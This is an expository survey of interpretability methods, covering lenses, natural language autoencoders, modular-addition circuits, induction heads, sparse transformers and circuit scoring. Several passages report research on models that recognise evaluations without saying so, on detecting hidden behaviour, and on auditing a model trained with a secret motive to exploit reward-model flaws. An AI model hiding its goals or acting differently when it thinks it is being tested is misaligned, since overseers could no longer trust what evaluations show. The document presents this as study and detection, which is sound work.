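Even a well-described entry may have nothing to do with the answer. In the May issue of Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026), researchers asked a model for the colour of grass and found two entries of a cross-layer transcoder that both seemed to mean "green", since they responded to similar texts and promoted words for green. Suppressing one changed the answer to "Red", but suppressing the other had no effect. The second entry fed into later entries about colour codes, and suppressing it when the model was asked for the code for green changed the answer from 00FF00 to 0000FF, the code for blue.

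The team repeated this with ten groups of three to five similar entries and asked Claude Opus 4.7 to rank them by how likely each was to affect the answer. Claude scored 0.457 from the texts alone, where 0 is perfect and random ranking would average 0.5. Adding the words that the entries promote and the later entries they feed into improved the score to 0.355. So in this small and deliberately difficult sample, the usual way of describing an entry gave almost no help in identifying which of several similar entries the model being studied was using. *Query Lens* (Lee, Bang and colleagues, 2026) likewise describes entries by both their inputs and their outputs, including effects that pass through later parts of the network.

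Researchers still use dictionaries. Anthropic builds tools with them, and the June issue of *Circuits Updates* introduced a variant called the turn-averaged sparse autoencoder. But *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) has separate sections on duplicated entries, absorption and instability between runs, so these problems are still current. Arora and colleagues found that circuits of neurons can be just as small as circuits of dictionary features, which removes one reason to train a dictionary.

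### The logit lens

The simplest way to turn a vector into words is the logit lens, which multiplies the vector by the unembedding matrix, as Geva and colleagues did with "Iron Man". It takes almost no compute and works well in late layers. In early layers it often gives nonsense, because later layers have yet to change how the vector represents things.

*Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues, 2023) addressed this by training a small correction for each layer. The corrected vector predicts the model's final output better, but researchers don't always want to know the final output. On a question with the answer "red" and the unspoken middle step "Mars", the tuned lens gives "red" from early on and mostly doesn't show "Mars". Because it is trained to predict the final word, it can produce the answer from early clues before the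 model has computed it.

### The Jacobian lens

In July 2026, Anthropic published a lens that depends on cause and effect instead. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, ask how a small change to the vector $h_{\ell,t}$, at layer $\ell$ and position $t$, would change the final vectors at that position and all later ones. The answer is a Jacobian, a table of slopes with one entry for each pair of numbers in the two vectors. They average this table over positions and over a thousand passages of 128 tokens each:

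$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}_{t,\;t' \ge t,\;\text{passage}}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\mathrm{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right], \qquad \mathrm{lens}(h_\ell) = \mathrm{softmax}\big(W_U\,\mathrm{norm}(J_\ell\,h_\ell)\big)$$

$W_U$ is the unembedding matrix and norm is the model's usual rescaling. If $J_\ell$ were the identity matrix, which leaves its input unchanged, this would be the logit lens.

Averaging is needed because a slope from a single passage reflects both what a direction generally represents and how the model uses it in that passage. In a question about legs, a "spider" direction makes "eight" more likely, but across a thousand unrelated passages, it mostly makes "spider" more likely. *A review of Anthropic's global workspace paper* explains that slopes also avoid the tuned lens's tendency to skip to the answer, because a tiny nudge is too small to trigger the further processing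 that a strong spider activation would cause. The lens needs no labels, and once the tables are computed, each reading takes one matrix multiplication per layer.

Hugging Face's *J-Space* (2026) compares the two lenses on Gemma 3 4B, a Google model with 34 layers, using the text "FACT: the animal that spins webs has". The animal's name is in neither the text nor the answer. Under the logit lens, the middle layers give continuations such as "been" and "not", "spider" and "legs" appear after layer 26, and "eight" appears at layer 29. Under the Jacobian lens, "spiders" appears at layer 21 and ranks first from layer 22 to 24, after which words such as "legs" and "claws" rank first.

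In Claude Sonnet 4.5, the lens's readings make sense from about 38% to 92% of the way through the layers. After that, they show the model's next word. Readings from successive layers can show intermediate results. When Claude Opus 4.5 works out (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, the lens gives 21 first, then 42, and 49 only in the last layers.

To test whether the model uses what the lens shows, Gurnee's team measured how much of the "spider" and "ant" directions the vector contained, then swapped the two amounts and changed nothing else. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then answered 6 instead of 8 when asked how many legs the animal that spins webs has. On 50 questions of this type, the swap led to the predicted answer 54% of the time in Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% in both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

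The swaps often fail. The team replaced France with China, or one animal with another, in questions about various facts, such as a country's capital or language. This worked in 76 of 192 cases, and in 101 when they doubled the strength of the swap. Most failures came where the lens had hardly shown the original word before the swap, as with small numbers. The model may represent small numbers in a way that does not match the words for them.

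### Information that the Jacobian lens leaves out

The words that the lens picks up account for at most a tenth of the variance in the activations, but that part matters a lot for some tasks. In another test, the team built directions for the unstated intermediate steps without using the lens, then split each into a part made of 25 lens directions and a remainder. Swapping the lens part changed the answer as predicted in 61% of trials, compared with 28% for the much larger remainder.

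Other tasks do not depend on it. When the team replaced "Spanish" with "French" in the vectors while the model processed a Spanish passage, the model named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez as an author in that language. But when the task was to continue the passage, the model still wrote fluent Spanish. It also represented the language in some other form, which it used for writing. Gurnee and colleagues compare this division with theories of conscious access in people. Scientists therefore cannot conclude from a word's absence from the reading that the model lacks the information or isn't using it.

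The lens also outputs only single tokens, so "photosynthesis" shows up as the fragment "phot". Its output is a list, and if "spider", "legs" and "eight" are all on it, the list does not show how they are related or how the model got from one to the next. In the review's terms, the lens finds variables but not algorithms.

Researchers have already improved the method in several ways:

- Gurnee's team built a template lens for about 12,700 common words, including long ones. For each word they averaged the activations at the ends of passages that lead up to it. This lens does read "photosynthesis", but like the tuned lens it sometimes jumps to the answer.
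- Blank and colleagues (2026), in *R-lens*, hold certain factors constant while computing the slopes, such as the divisor in the model's rescaling step, so that errors build up less on the way back to the early layers. Given a question about the capital of the country where sushi originated, their lens gives "Japan" at layer 2, and the ordinary one only at layer 14.
- Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, sort the activations into clusters, compute one Jacobian for each cluster and give little weight to the noisy ones. Their J++ lens brought out intermediate steps more reliably than either the Jacobian lens or the R-lens.

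Gurnee's team had left open whether the early layers contain no readable concepts or the lens they used just couldn't read them. The R-lens shows that at least some concepts are there. However, Blank and colleagues found no gain from the R-lens in the smallest models they tested, and *U-Space* (2026), a study of how models represent uncertainty, found no improvement in early layers for its task.

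Attempts to repeat the results have had mixed success. The review's author and two colleagues reproduced several experiments on Qwen 3.6 27B, averaging over only 25 passages. On GPT-2, a LessWrong post titled *J-Lens* reports that the logit lens did better in all 11 layers tested, with both 30 and 150 passages. GPT-2 is tiny by current standards, and Gurnee and colleagues say they do not know whether small models have the same kind of organisation. So a scientist studying a small model should check the lens on questions with known intermediate steps before relying on it.

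Results also depend on which words researchers look for. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) used the lens to predict whether a model would write a certain marker in its answer. The score is the chance that a case with the marker ranks above a case without it, so 0.5 is guessing. Anthropic's word list reached a median of 0.531 over four sets of prompts, and a longer list reached 0.717. A commenter on the review used a released lens to detect hidden behaviour and got 0.746, against 0.690 for a program that only weighed the words in the transcript. The difference was too small to pass the test the commenter had set in advance. The review recommends the lens for forming hypotheses but expresses more doubt about using it to confirm them.

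### Natural language autoencoders

A list of words is hard to interpret if the model represents something complicated, such as a suspicion about the user. In May 2026, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues at Anthropic presented the natural language autoencoder, which produces whole paragraphs. It has the same overall design as a sparse autoencoder, but its intermediate representation is text.

It consists of two copies of the language model under study. The verbalizer receives a prompt with the activation vector $h$ inserted in place of one token's embedding, and writes an explanation $z$ of up to about 500 tokens. The reconstructor, which has only the layers up to the one that $h$ came from, reads the explanation without seeing $h$ and has to produce the vector again. Training minimises the average of

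$$\lVert h - \mathrm{AR}(z)\rVert^2, \qquad z \sim \mathrm{AV}(h)$$

where AV is the verbalizer and AR the reconstructor. The idea is that a text from which one can rebuild the vector must contain most of what is in it.

Training from scratch produced gibberish, so the team first trained the verbalizer and reconstructor on summaries written by Claude Opus 4.5. They cut off ordinary texts at random points and asked Claude to list what a language model would be "thinking about" there. The verbalizer learned to write these summaries from the activations, and the reconstructor learned to produce the activations from the summaries. After this training, the reconstructions explained 30% to 40% of the variance in the activations.

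The team then trained the two copies together. The reconstructor learned by gradient descent on its error. The verbalizer could not learn that way, because gradients don't pass through a choice of words, so the team used reinforcement learning. The verbalizer wrote several explanations of the same vector, and training made those that led to a smaller error more likely. An extra penalty helped keep the text readable. The finished autoencoders explained 60% to 80% of the variance.

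This procedure does not reward explanations for being true. The reconstructor could in principle learn a private code in which odd phrases stand for certain vectors. To test for this, the team paraphrased the explanations, shuffled their points and translated them into French, and the reconstruction got only slightly worse. So most of the information seems to be in the meaning of the text. They also tested the explanations on five tasks where they knew what the activation should contain, such as a user's occupation implied by the conversation. Scores rose during training, though sometimes only a little, such as from 83% to 86% on a classification task with Claude Opus 4.6.

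### Fluent explanations that are wrong

The explanations contain many false statements. For example, one claimed that a text about Korean historical records mentioned the *Joseon Wangjo Sillok*, the annals of the Joseon dynasty, but the text did not name it. Training barely penalizes such errors, because the reconstructor can still produce nearly the right vector from a wrong title if it comes from the right dynasty. The rate of false statements stayed about the same throughout training, while the quality of the writing declined.

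The team found that the explanations were right more often about the general theme than about names, and more often about names than about quotations and other details. Statements that recurred in the explanations of neighbouring tokens were more likely to be true. On average, deleting a true statement harmed the reconstruction more than deleting a false one, but the difference was too noisy to use for checking individual statements.

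The statements discussed so far are about the input, so anyone can check them against the text. Researchers are more interested in what the model has inferred but not written down, and statements about that can't be checked this way. The verbalizer is itself a capable language model, so it may add a plausible inference that was never in the activation. Its earliest training was to imitate another model's guesses about what a model might be thinking, which could make this more likely.

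Fraser-Taliente's team therefore checked important explanations by other means. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian. The explanations mentioned Russian long before the answer began, as if the model had taken the user for a native Russian speaker. This gave the team a lead, and the evidence came from the training data, where they found questions that someone had translated into English while leaving the answers in the original language.

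The team tested whether the model uses what an explanation describes by editing the explanation. In one case, Claude Opus 4.6 was about to finish a couplet with "rabbit". The team changed rabbits to mice throughout the explanation, ran both versions through the reconstructor and added the difference between the two resulting vectors to the stream. This changed the rhyme to "mouse" or "house" only about half the time, and some of the new lines were odd. Replacing the whole vector with the one reconstructed from the edited explanation had no effect.

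They also looked for signs that Opus 4.6 represented a situation as a test without writing that it was one. They took 50 random tokens from each answer and counted the answer if at least one explanation mentioned a test. In 10 of 16 evaluations, more than 5% of answers were counted, and in seven of those 10 the model never wrote that it suspected a test. Only two of 50 ordinary coding sessions were counted, both of them conversations about designing evaluations. Rewriting the tests to look more realistic tended to lower the share of answers counted. These shares are useful for comparing situations, but they don't measure how strongly the model represents a situation as a test.

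In the audit of the secretly trained Haiku 3.5, agents with a natural language autoencoder could find the hidden motive even without access to the model's training data. The result depended on the layer. Explanations from a layer just before the model's middle mentioned the flaws in the reward model, while those from a layer two-thirds of the way through mentioned only individual habits.

An explanation covers one vector, at one layer and one position. It does not show which part of the vector led to which sentence, how the model computed the vector, or what later layers do with it. The method is also slow. Training on Gemma 3 27B took a day and a half on 16 Nvidia H100 processors, and explaining each vector requires generating about 500 tokens. Explaining every position becomes impractical for transcripts longer than about ten thousand tokens, so researchers must decide in advance which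 parts to read.

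## Small networks whose computation has been worked out

Nobody can fully check what a natural language autoencoder writes about a large model, but researchers can check an explanation of a very small network much more closely. They can run the network on every possible input, write a formula for what it computes, and test whether the answers stay right when the formula replaces the network's own numbers. The most thoroughly studied of these networks do addition.

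### Addition on a circle

In modular addition, you add two numbers and keep the remainder after dividing by a fixed number $p$. On a clock face $p$ is 12, so three hours after ten o'clock is one o'clock. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a one-layer transformer with four attention heads and 512 neurons to do this with $p = 113$. It reads "a b =" and gives the remainder at the last position. The team trained it on 30% of the 12,769 possible questions. It learned to answer the rest too, but only long after it had memorized the training questions.

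The network turns each number into an angle. Let $w = 2\pi k/p$, where the whole number $k$, called the frequency, determines how far apart neighbouring numbers are on the circle. The embedding represents $a$ as $\cos wa$ and $\sin wa$, the coordinates of a point on the circle, and does the same for $b$. The attention heads and neurons then combine the two points into the cosine and sine of the summed angle, as in a school trigonometry exercise:

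$$\cos w(a+b) = \cos wa\,\cos wb - \sin wa\,\sin wb$$
$$\sin w(a+b) = \sin wa\,\cos wb + \cos wa\,\sin wb$$

Finally, the output weights give each possible answer $c$ a score:

$$\cos w(a+b)\,\cos wc + \sin w(a+b)\,\sin wc = \cos w(a+b-c)$$

The score is highest when $a+b-c$ is a multiple of $p$, because the angle is then a whole number of turns.

Take $p = 5$, $k = 1$, $a = 3$ and $b = 4$. Neighbouring numbers are 72 degrees apart, so 3 is at 216 degrees, with coordinates (−0.81, −0.59), and 4 is at 288 degrees, with coordinates (0.31, −0.95). The first identity gives $(-0.81)(0.31) - (-0.59)(-0.95) = -0.81$ and the second gives 0.59. These are the coordinates of 144 degrees, which is where 2 is. The scores are:

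| Answer $c$ | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $a+b-c$ | 7 | 6 | 5 | 4 | 3 |
| Score | −0.81 | 0.31 | 1 | 0.31 | −0.81 |

The network answers 2, which is correct, since 7 divided by 5 leaves 2.

The second step requires multiplying something that depends on $a$ by something that depends on $b$. Attention heads can do this because a head's output is an attention weight times the information the head carries, and both depend on the input. Nanda and colleagues found that the attention weights in two of the four heads vary as waves in $a$ and $b$, and that these heads carry waves of the same frequency. The non-linear function in the neurons can also multiply.

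With $p = 113$, one frequency is not enough to separate the right answer clearly from the wrong ones. At $k = 14$, an answer that is wrong by 8 scores 0.998, because 14 × 8 = 112 is one step short of a full turn of 113. At $k = 35$, the same wrong answer scores −0.990. The network used five frequencies (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52) and added up their scores, so that only the right answer scores high on all of them.

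### The evidence for the algorithm

Nanda and colleagues first found the waves in the network's weights by applying a Fourier transform, which splits a series of numbers into waves, to the embedding table. Only six frequencies had a substantial size, and later parts of the network used five of them.

They then compared the formula with the network's roughly 1.4 million scores, 113 for each of the 12,769 questions. A sum of five cosines, with one fitted coefficient each, explained 95% of the scores' variance. When they used this sum in place of the network's own scores, the loss on the test questions fell from 0.00000024 to 0.00000005, so whatever the network computes besides the algorithm slightly hurts its answers.

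For 433 of the 512 neurons, a formula made of waves of a single frequency and their products explained more than 85% of the variance in the neuron's activation. Replacing all 433 neurons' activations with these formulas raised the loss by only 3%.

The ablations are the strongest evidence. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the scores raised the loss considerably, while removing any other frequency did not. The neurons affect the scores almost entirely through ten directions, a cosine and a sine for each frequency. Removing those ten directions from the activations raised the loss to 5.27, which is worse than the 4.73 that would result from giving all 113 answers equal probability.

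Four more networks, trained from different random starting values, used the same algorithm, but each had a different set of three or four frequencies.

### Clock and pizza

In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) called this algorithm the clock and asked what a network does if its attention heads cannot multiply. They trained a network with $p = 59$ and attention weights fixed so that the heads always mixed $a$ and $b$ equally, and it still learned the task.

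An equal mix of two points on a circle is the point halfway between them. In the example with $p = 5$, the midpoint of 3 and 4 is (−0.25, −0.77). Three pairs of numbers have a sum with remainder 2: 1 and 1, 3 and 4, and 0 and 2. Their midpoints all lie on one straight line through the centre, although not all on the same side of it. Every other answer has its own line. The network therefore has to work out which line the midpoint is closest to, whichever side it is on. An absolute value ignores the side, and two ReLU neurons can compute one, since $|x| = \mathrm{ReLU}(x) + \mathrm{ReLU}(-x)$. Zhong and colleagues named this the pizza algorithm, because the regions around the lines look like slices. Its scores are approximately

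$$\left|\cos\frac{w(a-b)}{2}\right|\,\cos w(a+b-c)$$

This is the clock's score multiplied by the midpoint's distance from the centre.

| $a$ and $b$ | Distance of midpoint from centre | Clock's score for 2 | Pizza's score for 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 and 4 | 0.81 | 1 | 0.81 |
| 0 and 2 | 0.31 | 1 | 0.31 |

The pizza algorithm therefore favours the correct answer less strongly when the two numbers are far apart on the circle. If $p$ is even, it can fail completely for numbers directly opposite each other. On a clock face, 1 and 7 have the same midpoint as 2 and 8, the centre, but the answers are 8 and 10. A network can get around this by using several circles, in which different pairs are far apart. When Zhong and colleagues kept only one circle of their pizza network, it answered 32.8% of the questions correctly, and with three it answered 91.4%.

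The two formulas make different predictions, which the team tested. In the network with fixed attention, the score of the right answer depended strongly on $a - b$. When they isolated one circle, the pizza formula explained 99% of the variance in the scores and the clock formula explained 75%. In a network with ordinary attention, the score of the right answer hardly depended on $a - b$.

Zhong and colleagues trained many networks between these two extremes. As they gave the learned attention weights more influence, the method the networks learned changed fairly sharply from pizza to clock. In wider networks, the change came at a higher level of influence. Many networks used neither method. Only 34% of the one-layer transformers arranged the numbers in circles, and with two to four layers the share was 6% to 12%. The others used lines or more complicated curves, which the team did not explain.

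### Whether the two algorithms are one family

Later work suggests that explaining one network can reveal more about others than we might expect if networks can learn unrelated algorithms for something as simple as addition.

*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues, 2025) describes both algorithms as versions of a method that resembles the Chinese Remainder Theorem, which lets you identify a number from its remainders. For example, the only number below 91 that leaves 3 when divided by 7 and 10 when divided by 13 is 10. In the networks, each frequency similarly narrows the answer down to a neighbourhood on its own circle, and only one answer lies in all the neighbourhoods. The theory predicts that the number of frequencies grows with the logarithm of $p$. The team confirmed this for many values of $p$ in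 clocks, pizzas and networks without attention, which supports this description of the algorithms.

Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, argue that the clock, as Zhong and colleagues described it, does not arise in practice. They examined the inputs to the neurons, before the ReLU, in hundreds of trained networks. The inputs formed the same disc of midpoints in networks with ordinary attention and in those with fixed attention, and even in a clock network that Zhong's team had published. Networks that receive the two numbers side by side, instead of added together, form a torus, the surface of a ring. Adding the torus's two pairs of coordinates gives the disc, so the team treats the disc as a simplified torus.

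Neurons can produce the products themselves, as a calculation for a simplified neuron shows. Suppose the activation function squares its input instead of using a ReLU. The neuron's input weights follow a wave that is shifted by an angle $\varphi$, and its output weights follow a wave shifted by $2\varphi$. It then adds to the score of $c$

$$\big[\cos(wa+\varphi) + \cos(wb+\varphi)\big]^2 \cos(wc + 2\varphi)$$

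If the shifts of many such neurons are spread evenly around the circle, every term that still contains $\varphi$ cancels out in the average, leaving

$$\cos^2\!\left(\frac{w(a-b)}{2}\right)\cos w(a+b-c)$$

This is the pizza formula with a square in place of the absolute value. In *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) found these conditions in trained ReLU networks with 512 neurons and $p = 23$. Each neuron had one frequency, its output shift was twice its input shift, and the shifts within a frequency were spread almost evenly. They describe the result as a majority vote, in which individual neurons are unreliable but their errors cancel.

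The vote is not perfect, because two wrong answers also get positive scores. When $a$ and $b$ differ, adding up the last formula over all 11 frequencies for $p = 23$ gives 5.25 for the right answer, about 2.4 each for $2a$ and $2b$, and −0.5 for every other answer. He and colleagues therefore call the function that the network computes a flawed indicator of the right answer.

The calculation also suggests why the studies disagree about the clock. Nanda and colleagues fitted waves to the neurons' activations after the ReLU and found products of waves in $a$ and $b$. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues looked before the ReLU and found only sums. Both findings can be right, because the square of a sum contains products. How much of the multiplication the attention heads do is still in dispute. The newer result also assumes that each neuron's input is a sum of one wave in $a$ and one in $b$, so it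 does not obviously cover the networks without circles that Zhong and colleagues found.

Networks that share an algorithm can implement it with different numbers of neurons. In *Grokking Can Be Steered*, Sager, Aceituno and colleagues (2026) trained networks with $p = 31$ under many learning rules. Every rule that led to generalization produced the same wave-based computation, and their checks ruled out the pizza version. The networks received the two numbers side by side, as did those in which Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues found a torus. With a standard rule, the computation used the equivalent of 154 of the 256 neurons in the first layer. Rescaling the learning signals to be equally strong for all neurons raised this to 254 and lowered test accuracy from 99.8% to 97.6%. Networks that spread the computation over more neurons were less affected when neurons were deleted, while those that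 concentrated it in fewer neurons later learned subtraction about twice as fast.

In Creel's terms, these networks share an algorithm but differ in structure, and how similar they look depends on how coarsely we describe them.

### Attention-only models and the induction head

Before the work on modular addition, researchers worked out how transformers with attention heads but no neurons compute. Apart from the rescaling steps, the only non-linear part of such a model is the softmax that produces the attention weights. Elhage and colleagues could therefore reduce each head in a one-layer model to two large tables, with no hidden steps in between left to explain. One table gives the score that a head at token A assigns to token B, and the other gives how much attending to B raises the score of each possible next token. Anthropic noted that this approach becomes impossible once the model has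 even one layer of ReLU neurons. Nanda and colleagues were able to explain such a layer because they could guess which waves to look for.

With two layers, the heads can work together. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) uses the resulting circuit, the induction head, as one of its examples of a mechanism that researchers have identified. Suppose a text mentions Pietro Mennea, whose surname consists of the tokens "Men" and "nea", and later the token "Men" appears again. The model should predict "nea". It does so in two steps:

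1. A head in the first layer, called a previous-token head, attends from each position to the one before it and copies information about that token. The stream at "nea" now indicates that the token before it was "Men".
2. A head in the second layer, the induction head, looks from the new "Men" for a position where the previous token was "Men". It finds "nea" and raises the score of "nea" as the next token.

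A single layer cannot do this, because its heads see only the tokens and their positions. A head at the second "Men" could find the first one, but the stream there contains nothing about the token that came next. The rule depends only on repetition, so it also works for tokens that never occurred together in training. Researchers can therefore test it by giving a model the same random series of tokens twice. Knowledge of ordinary text does not help with this, so a model that predicts the second copy well must be using the first.

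Researchers have since found heads that behave this way in much larger models, so this mechanism carries over better than the addition algorithm does. But a head in a large model that acts as an induction head on repeated text may do other things on other text.

### Transformers with mostly zero weights

Researchers can also train a network to be easier to explain. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI did this with transformers that write Python code (*Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, 2025). After each training step, they kept only the largest weights and set the others to zero. In the sparsest models, about one weight in a thousand is nonzero, so each neuron can read from and write to only a few numbers in the residual stream.

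The team wrote 20 simple tasks, each a choice between two continuations, such as closing a text string with a single or double quotation mark. For each task, they searched for the smallest part of the model that still performs well when everything else is fixed at its average activation. These circuits had about one-sixteenth as many connections as the circuits in ordinary (dense) models that predict text equally well.

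The circuit for closing a string has 12 nodes (single neurons and other individual channels) and 9 connections. One neuron detects an opening quotation mark of either type. Another is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. At the end of the string, an attention head uses the first signal to find the opening mark and copies the second signal, which determines the closing mark. The main components have 41 connections to the rest of the network, of which the circuit uses 9. Gao and colleagues therefore think someone might have found the circuit without starting from the task.

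The researchers used their explanation of a second circuit to predict the model's mistakes. The model has to close a list with one bracket, or with two if the list is inside another list. One head averages an "open bracket" signal over the text so far, and another checks whether the average is above a threshold. The same number of brackets gives a lower average in a longer text. Two open brackets give 0.2 in 10 tokens but 0.02 in 100 tokens, which is less than the 0.1 that a single bracket gives in 10 tokens. The researchers therefore expected the model to close long nested lists with one bracket instead of two, and it did. Dense models of similar ability made the same mistake. This is better evidence for the explanation than a good score on the original task, because the researchers had not chosen the circuit for its performance on such lists.

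The team explained only three circuits by hand, chosen because they looked simple, and each took about a day. Some of the nodes also do other things outside the task. The team tested the circuits by fixing the rest of the network at its average, which is a fairly lenient test. A stricter test gives the supposedly irrelevant parts random values taken from other texts, and the team found this much harder to pass.

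In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026), researchers could explain many of the sparse models' nonzero weights one at a time, but could not do the same for Pythia-70m, a small dense model. This fits the idea that sparse training changes what a single weight does. In a dense model, one weight can contribute something different to each of many circuits.

Gao and colleagues estimate that their sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing as dense models of the same ability, both to train and to run, partly because current chips are built to multiply full matrices. At a fixed total size, sparser models are worse at predicting text. Adding more weights while keeping the number of nonzero weights constant improves both prediction and interpretability, but the team could not keep models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights.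 They do not expect such models ever to match the best dense ones.

The researchers therefore also tried to use a sparse model to explain a dense one. They trained the sparse model together with bridges, which convert one model's activations into the other's before every attention and MLP step. They then changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark from double to single and used the bridges to carry the change into the dense model. The dense model became much more likely to write a single mark. The effect was weaker in a second test, on whether a line of code should end in a colon.

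These tests show that the dense model has a direction that works like the signal in the sparse model. Because training pushed the two models' activations to match, the dense model could have this direction without computing it by the same steps. Gao and colleagues call the results preliminary.

### Proofs of how well a network performs

A good explanation of a network should help to prove something about it. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) tested this on small attention-only transformers that read several numbers and output the largest, aiming to prove that a network's accuracy is at least a certain value. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) describes the general form of the method, in which researchers turn an explanation into a program that takes the network's weights and returns a guaranteed minimum.

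Running the network on every possible input always gives an exact answer. With four numbers between 0 and 63, that means 16.8 million inputs, and each additional number multiplies the work by 64. If we know that the network attends mostly to the largest number and then copies it to the output, a program can check these two claims separately. One 64 × 64 table shows whether each number gets more attention than every smaller one, and another shows which answer each number promotes. Together the tables have 8,192 entries, compared with the 16.8 million runs needed to test every input.

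The shorter proof gives a weaker guarantee because the explanation never fits the weights exactly, and the proof must allow for the largest error that the unexplained part could cause. If that part consists of 128 terms of size 0.1 with no pattern in their signs, their sum will typically be about 1.1, but a proof that doesn't use the signs must allow for 12.8. Such errors add up from one step to the next. The researchers name this as the main obstacle to short proofs, and they suggest that it may be necessary to settle for estimates of the typical case.

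They also found that the better an explanation matched the network, the stronger the guarantee was for a given length of proof. This makes the guarantee a useful way to grade explanations, since it doesn't depend on the choice of test inputs. But they could not do much to shorten the part of the proof about what the heads copy. The networks also had no neurons, and the proofs led to no new insight into them.

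### What fails to carry over to large models

In all these cases, the researchers knew the task exactly, which matters even for simple arithmetic. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) examines a one-layer transformer that multiplies modulo the prime $p = 113$. Earlier work had found that multiplication networks used nearly all frequencies, which suggested a more complicated algorithm than for addition. The paper shows that the ordinary Fourier transform was the wrong tool for multiplication. Modulo $p$, every number from 1 to $p - 1$ is a power of one fixed number, so two numbers can be multiplied by adding their exponents. Modulo 5, for example, 3 is $2^3$ and 4 is $2^2$, so their product is $2^5$. The powers of 2 repeat every four steps, so this equals $2^1 = 2$, the remainder when 12 is divided by 5. When the numbers are arranged by their exponents, the network uses only a few frequencies and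 adds on a circle, as addition networks do. Researchers could see this because they knew some number theory, but no comparable theory describes how to decide whether a newspaper article is hostile to immigrants.

Researchers can also check an addition network on all 12,769 possible questions. Any check of a language model covers only a tiny sample of its possible inputs, because even a text of ten tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000 has about $10^{47}$ versions. The addition network also does only addition, while the neurons and heads that matter for one task in a language model serve many others. A description that fits them on one task may be wrong on the next.

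Depth is another difference. In an attention-only model, information either passes through one of a layer's heads or skips the layer. GPT-2 small has 12 layers of 12 heads, which gives $13^{12}$ routes from input to output, about 23 trillion, even without counting the neurons. Nanda and colleagues' network had no rescaling step and only one layer, with four heads, so there were no later layers to repair or counteract what an earlier one did.

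Sparse weights would make computation easier to trace, but current language models don't have them. Each neuron in DeepSeek-V4-Pro has 21,504 weights, while the main components of the string-closing circuit have 41 connections. Gao and colleagues suggest two ways forward. One is to train sparse models up to about the ability of GPT-3, an OpenAI model from 2020, and look for recurring patterns that might also exist in larger dense models. The other is to train a sparse model with bridges on only a narrow but important type of text, such as text in which a model refuses a request or deceives someone. They acknowledge that capable models may perform complex tasks in ways that have no simple description.

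## Tracing computations through large language models

Researchers have not explained any large language model as thoroughly as they have explained the networks that do modular addition. They usually pick one behaviour, such as completing a certain kind of sentence, and look for the part of the model that produces it, which they call a circuit.

### Scores for a circuit

A circuit is a small set of the nodes and connections in a model's computation that, according to researchers, accounts for the behaviour being studied. A node is a unit such as an attention head, a neuron or a dictionary entry, usually counted separately at each token position. A connection means that one node's value affects another's.

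Arora and colleagues evaluate circuits with two scores. Let $m$ be a measure of the behaviour, such as the score of the right token minus the score of a wrong one. $m(M)$ is its value for the full model. $m(C)$ is its value when only the circuit $C$ runs normally and every other node has its average activation. $m(\bar C)$ is the reverse, with only the circuit's nodes averaged, and in $m(\varnothing)$ all nodes are averaged. Then

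$$\text{faithfulness} = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(M) - m(\varnothing)}, \qquad \text{completeness} = \frac{m(\bar C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(M) - m(\varnothing)}$$

A perfect circuit has a faithfulness of 1, meaning it reproduces the behaviour on its own, and a completeness of 0, meaning the model cannot produce the behaviour without it. Despite the name, a lower completeness score is therefore better.

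The capped sum from earlier, $y = \min(1, a+b)$ with $a$ and $b$ both at 1, shows why one score is not enough. If we ablate units by setting them to zero, a circuit containing only $a$ has a perfect faithfulness of 1. But $b$ alone also produces the full output, so the circuit's completeness is also 1, the worst possible value. Only the circuit with both units has a faithfulness of 1 and a completeness of 0.

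### Activation patching and the indirect-object circuit

Researchers often use activation patching to find a circuit. They run the model on two similar inputs, copy an activation from one run into the other, and see how the output changes. The copied value comes from a real run, so patching removes only the information that differs between the two inputs. Han and colleagues used this method in their experiment with "the key" and "the keys".

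Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, used patching to find the best-known circuit in a language model. They studied how GPT-2 small continues "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary", the indirect object. A simple rule gives the right answer: find the names, drop the one that occurs twice, and output the other. Across 100,000 such sentences, the model's score (logit) for the right name was 3.56 higher on average than for the repeated name, and it was higher in 99.3% of cases. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) reports an accuracy of only about 80% on the same task, probably because there the right name has to outscore every other token as well.

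The comparison sentences had the same structure but three unrelated names, so that no name was repeated. Wang's team patched one head at a time, and let the change reach only the part of the model they were asking about, without passing through other heads. They worked backwards from the output:

1. Three late heads turned out to write "Mary" to the output. On average they gave the correct name an attention weight of 0.59. When the team simulated one of these heads attending to a given name, that name was among the five tokens it promoted most in over 95% of cases, compared with less than 20% for an average head. Two other heads did the opposite and lowered the score of the name they attended to.
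2. Four heads in the middle layers make the three late heads attend to "Mary" and ignore "John". They attend to the second "John" and pass on where the first "John" is, and to a lesser extent which name it is.
3. These four heads depend on earlier ones, which are active at the second "John". Some of the earlier heads attend to the first "John". Others are induction heads, which attend to the token after it.

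The induction heads predict the next token on repeated random text, but in step 3 they mark that a name is repeated and where it first occurred. Someone who labelled these heads from the random-text test alone would have missed this role.

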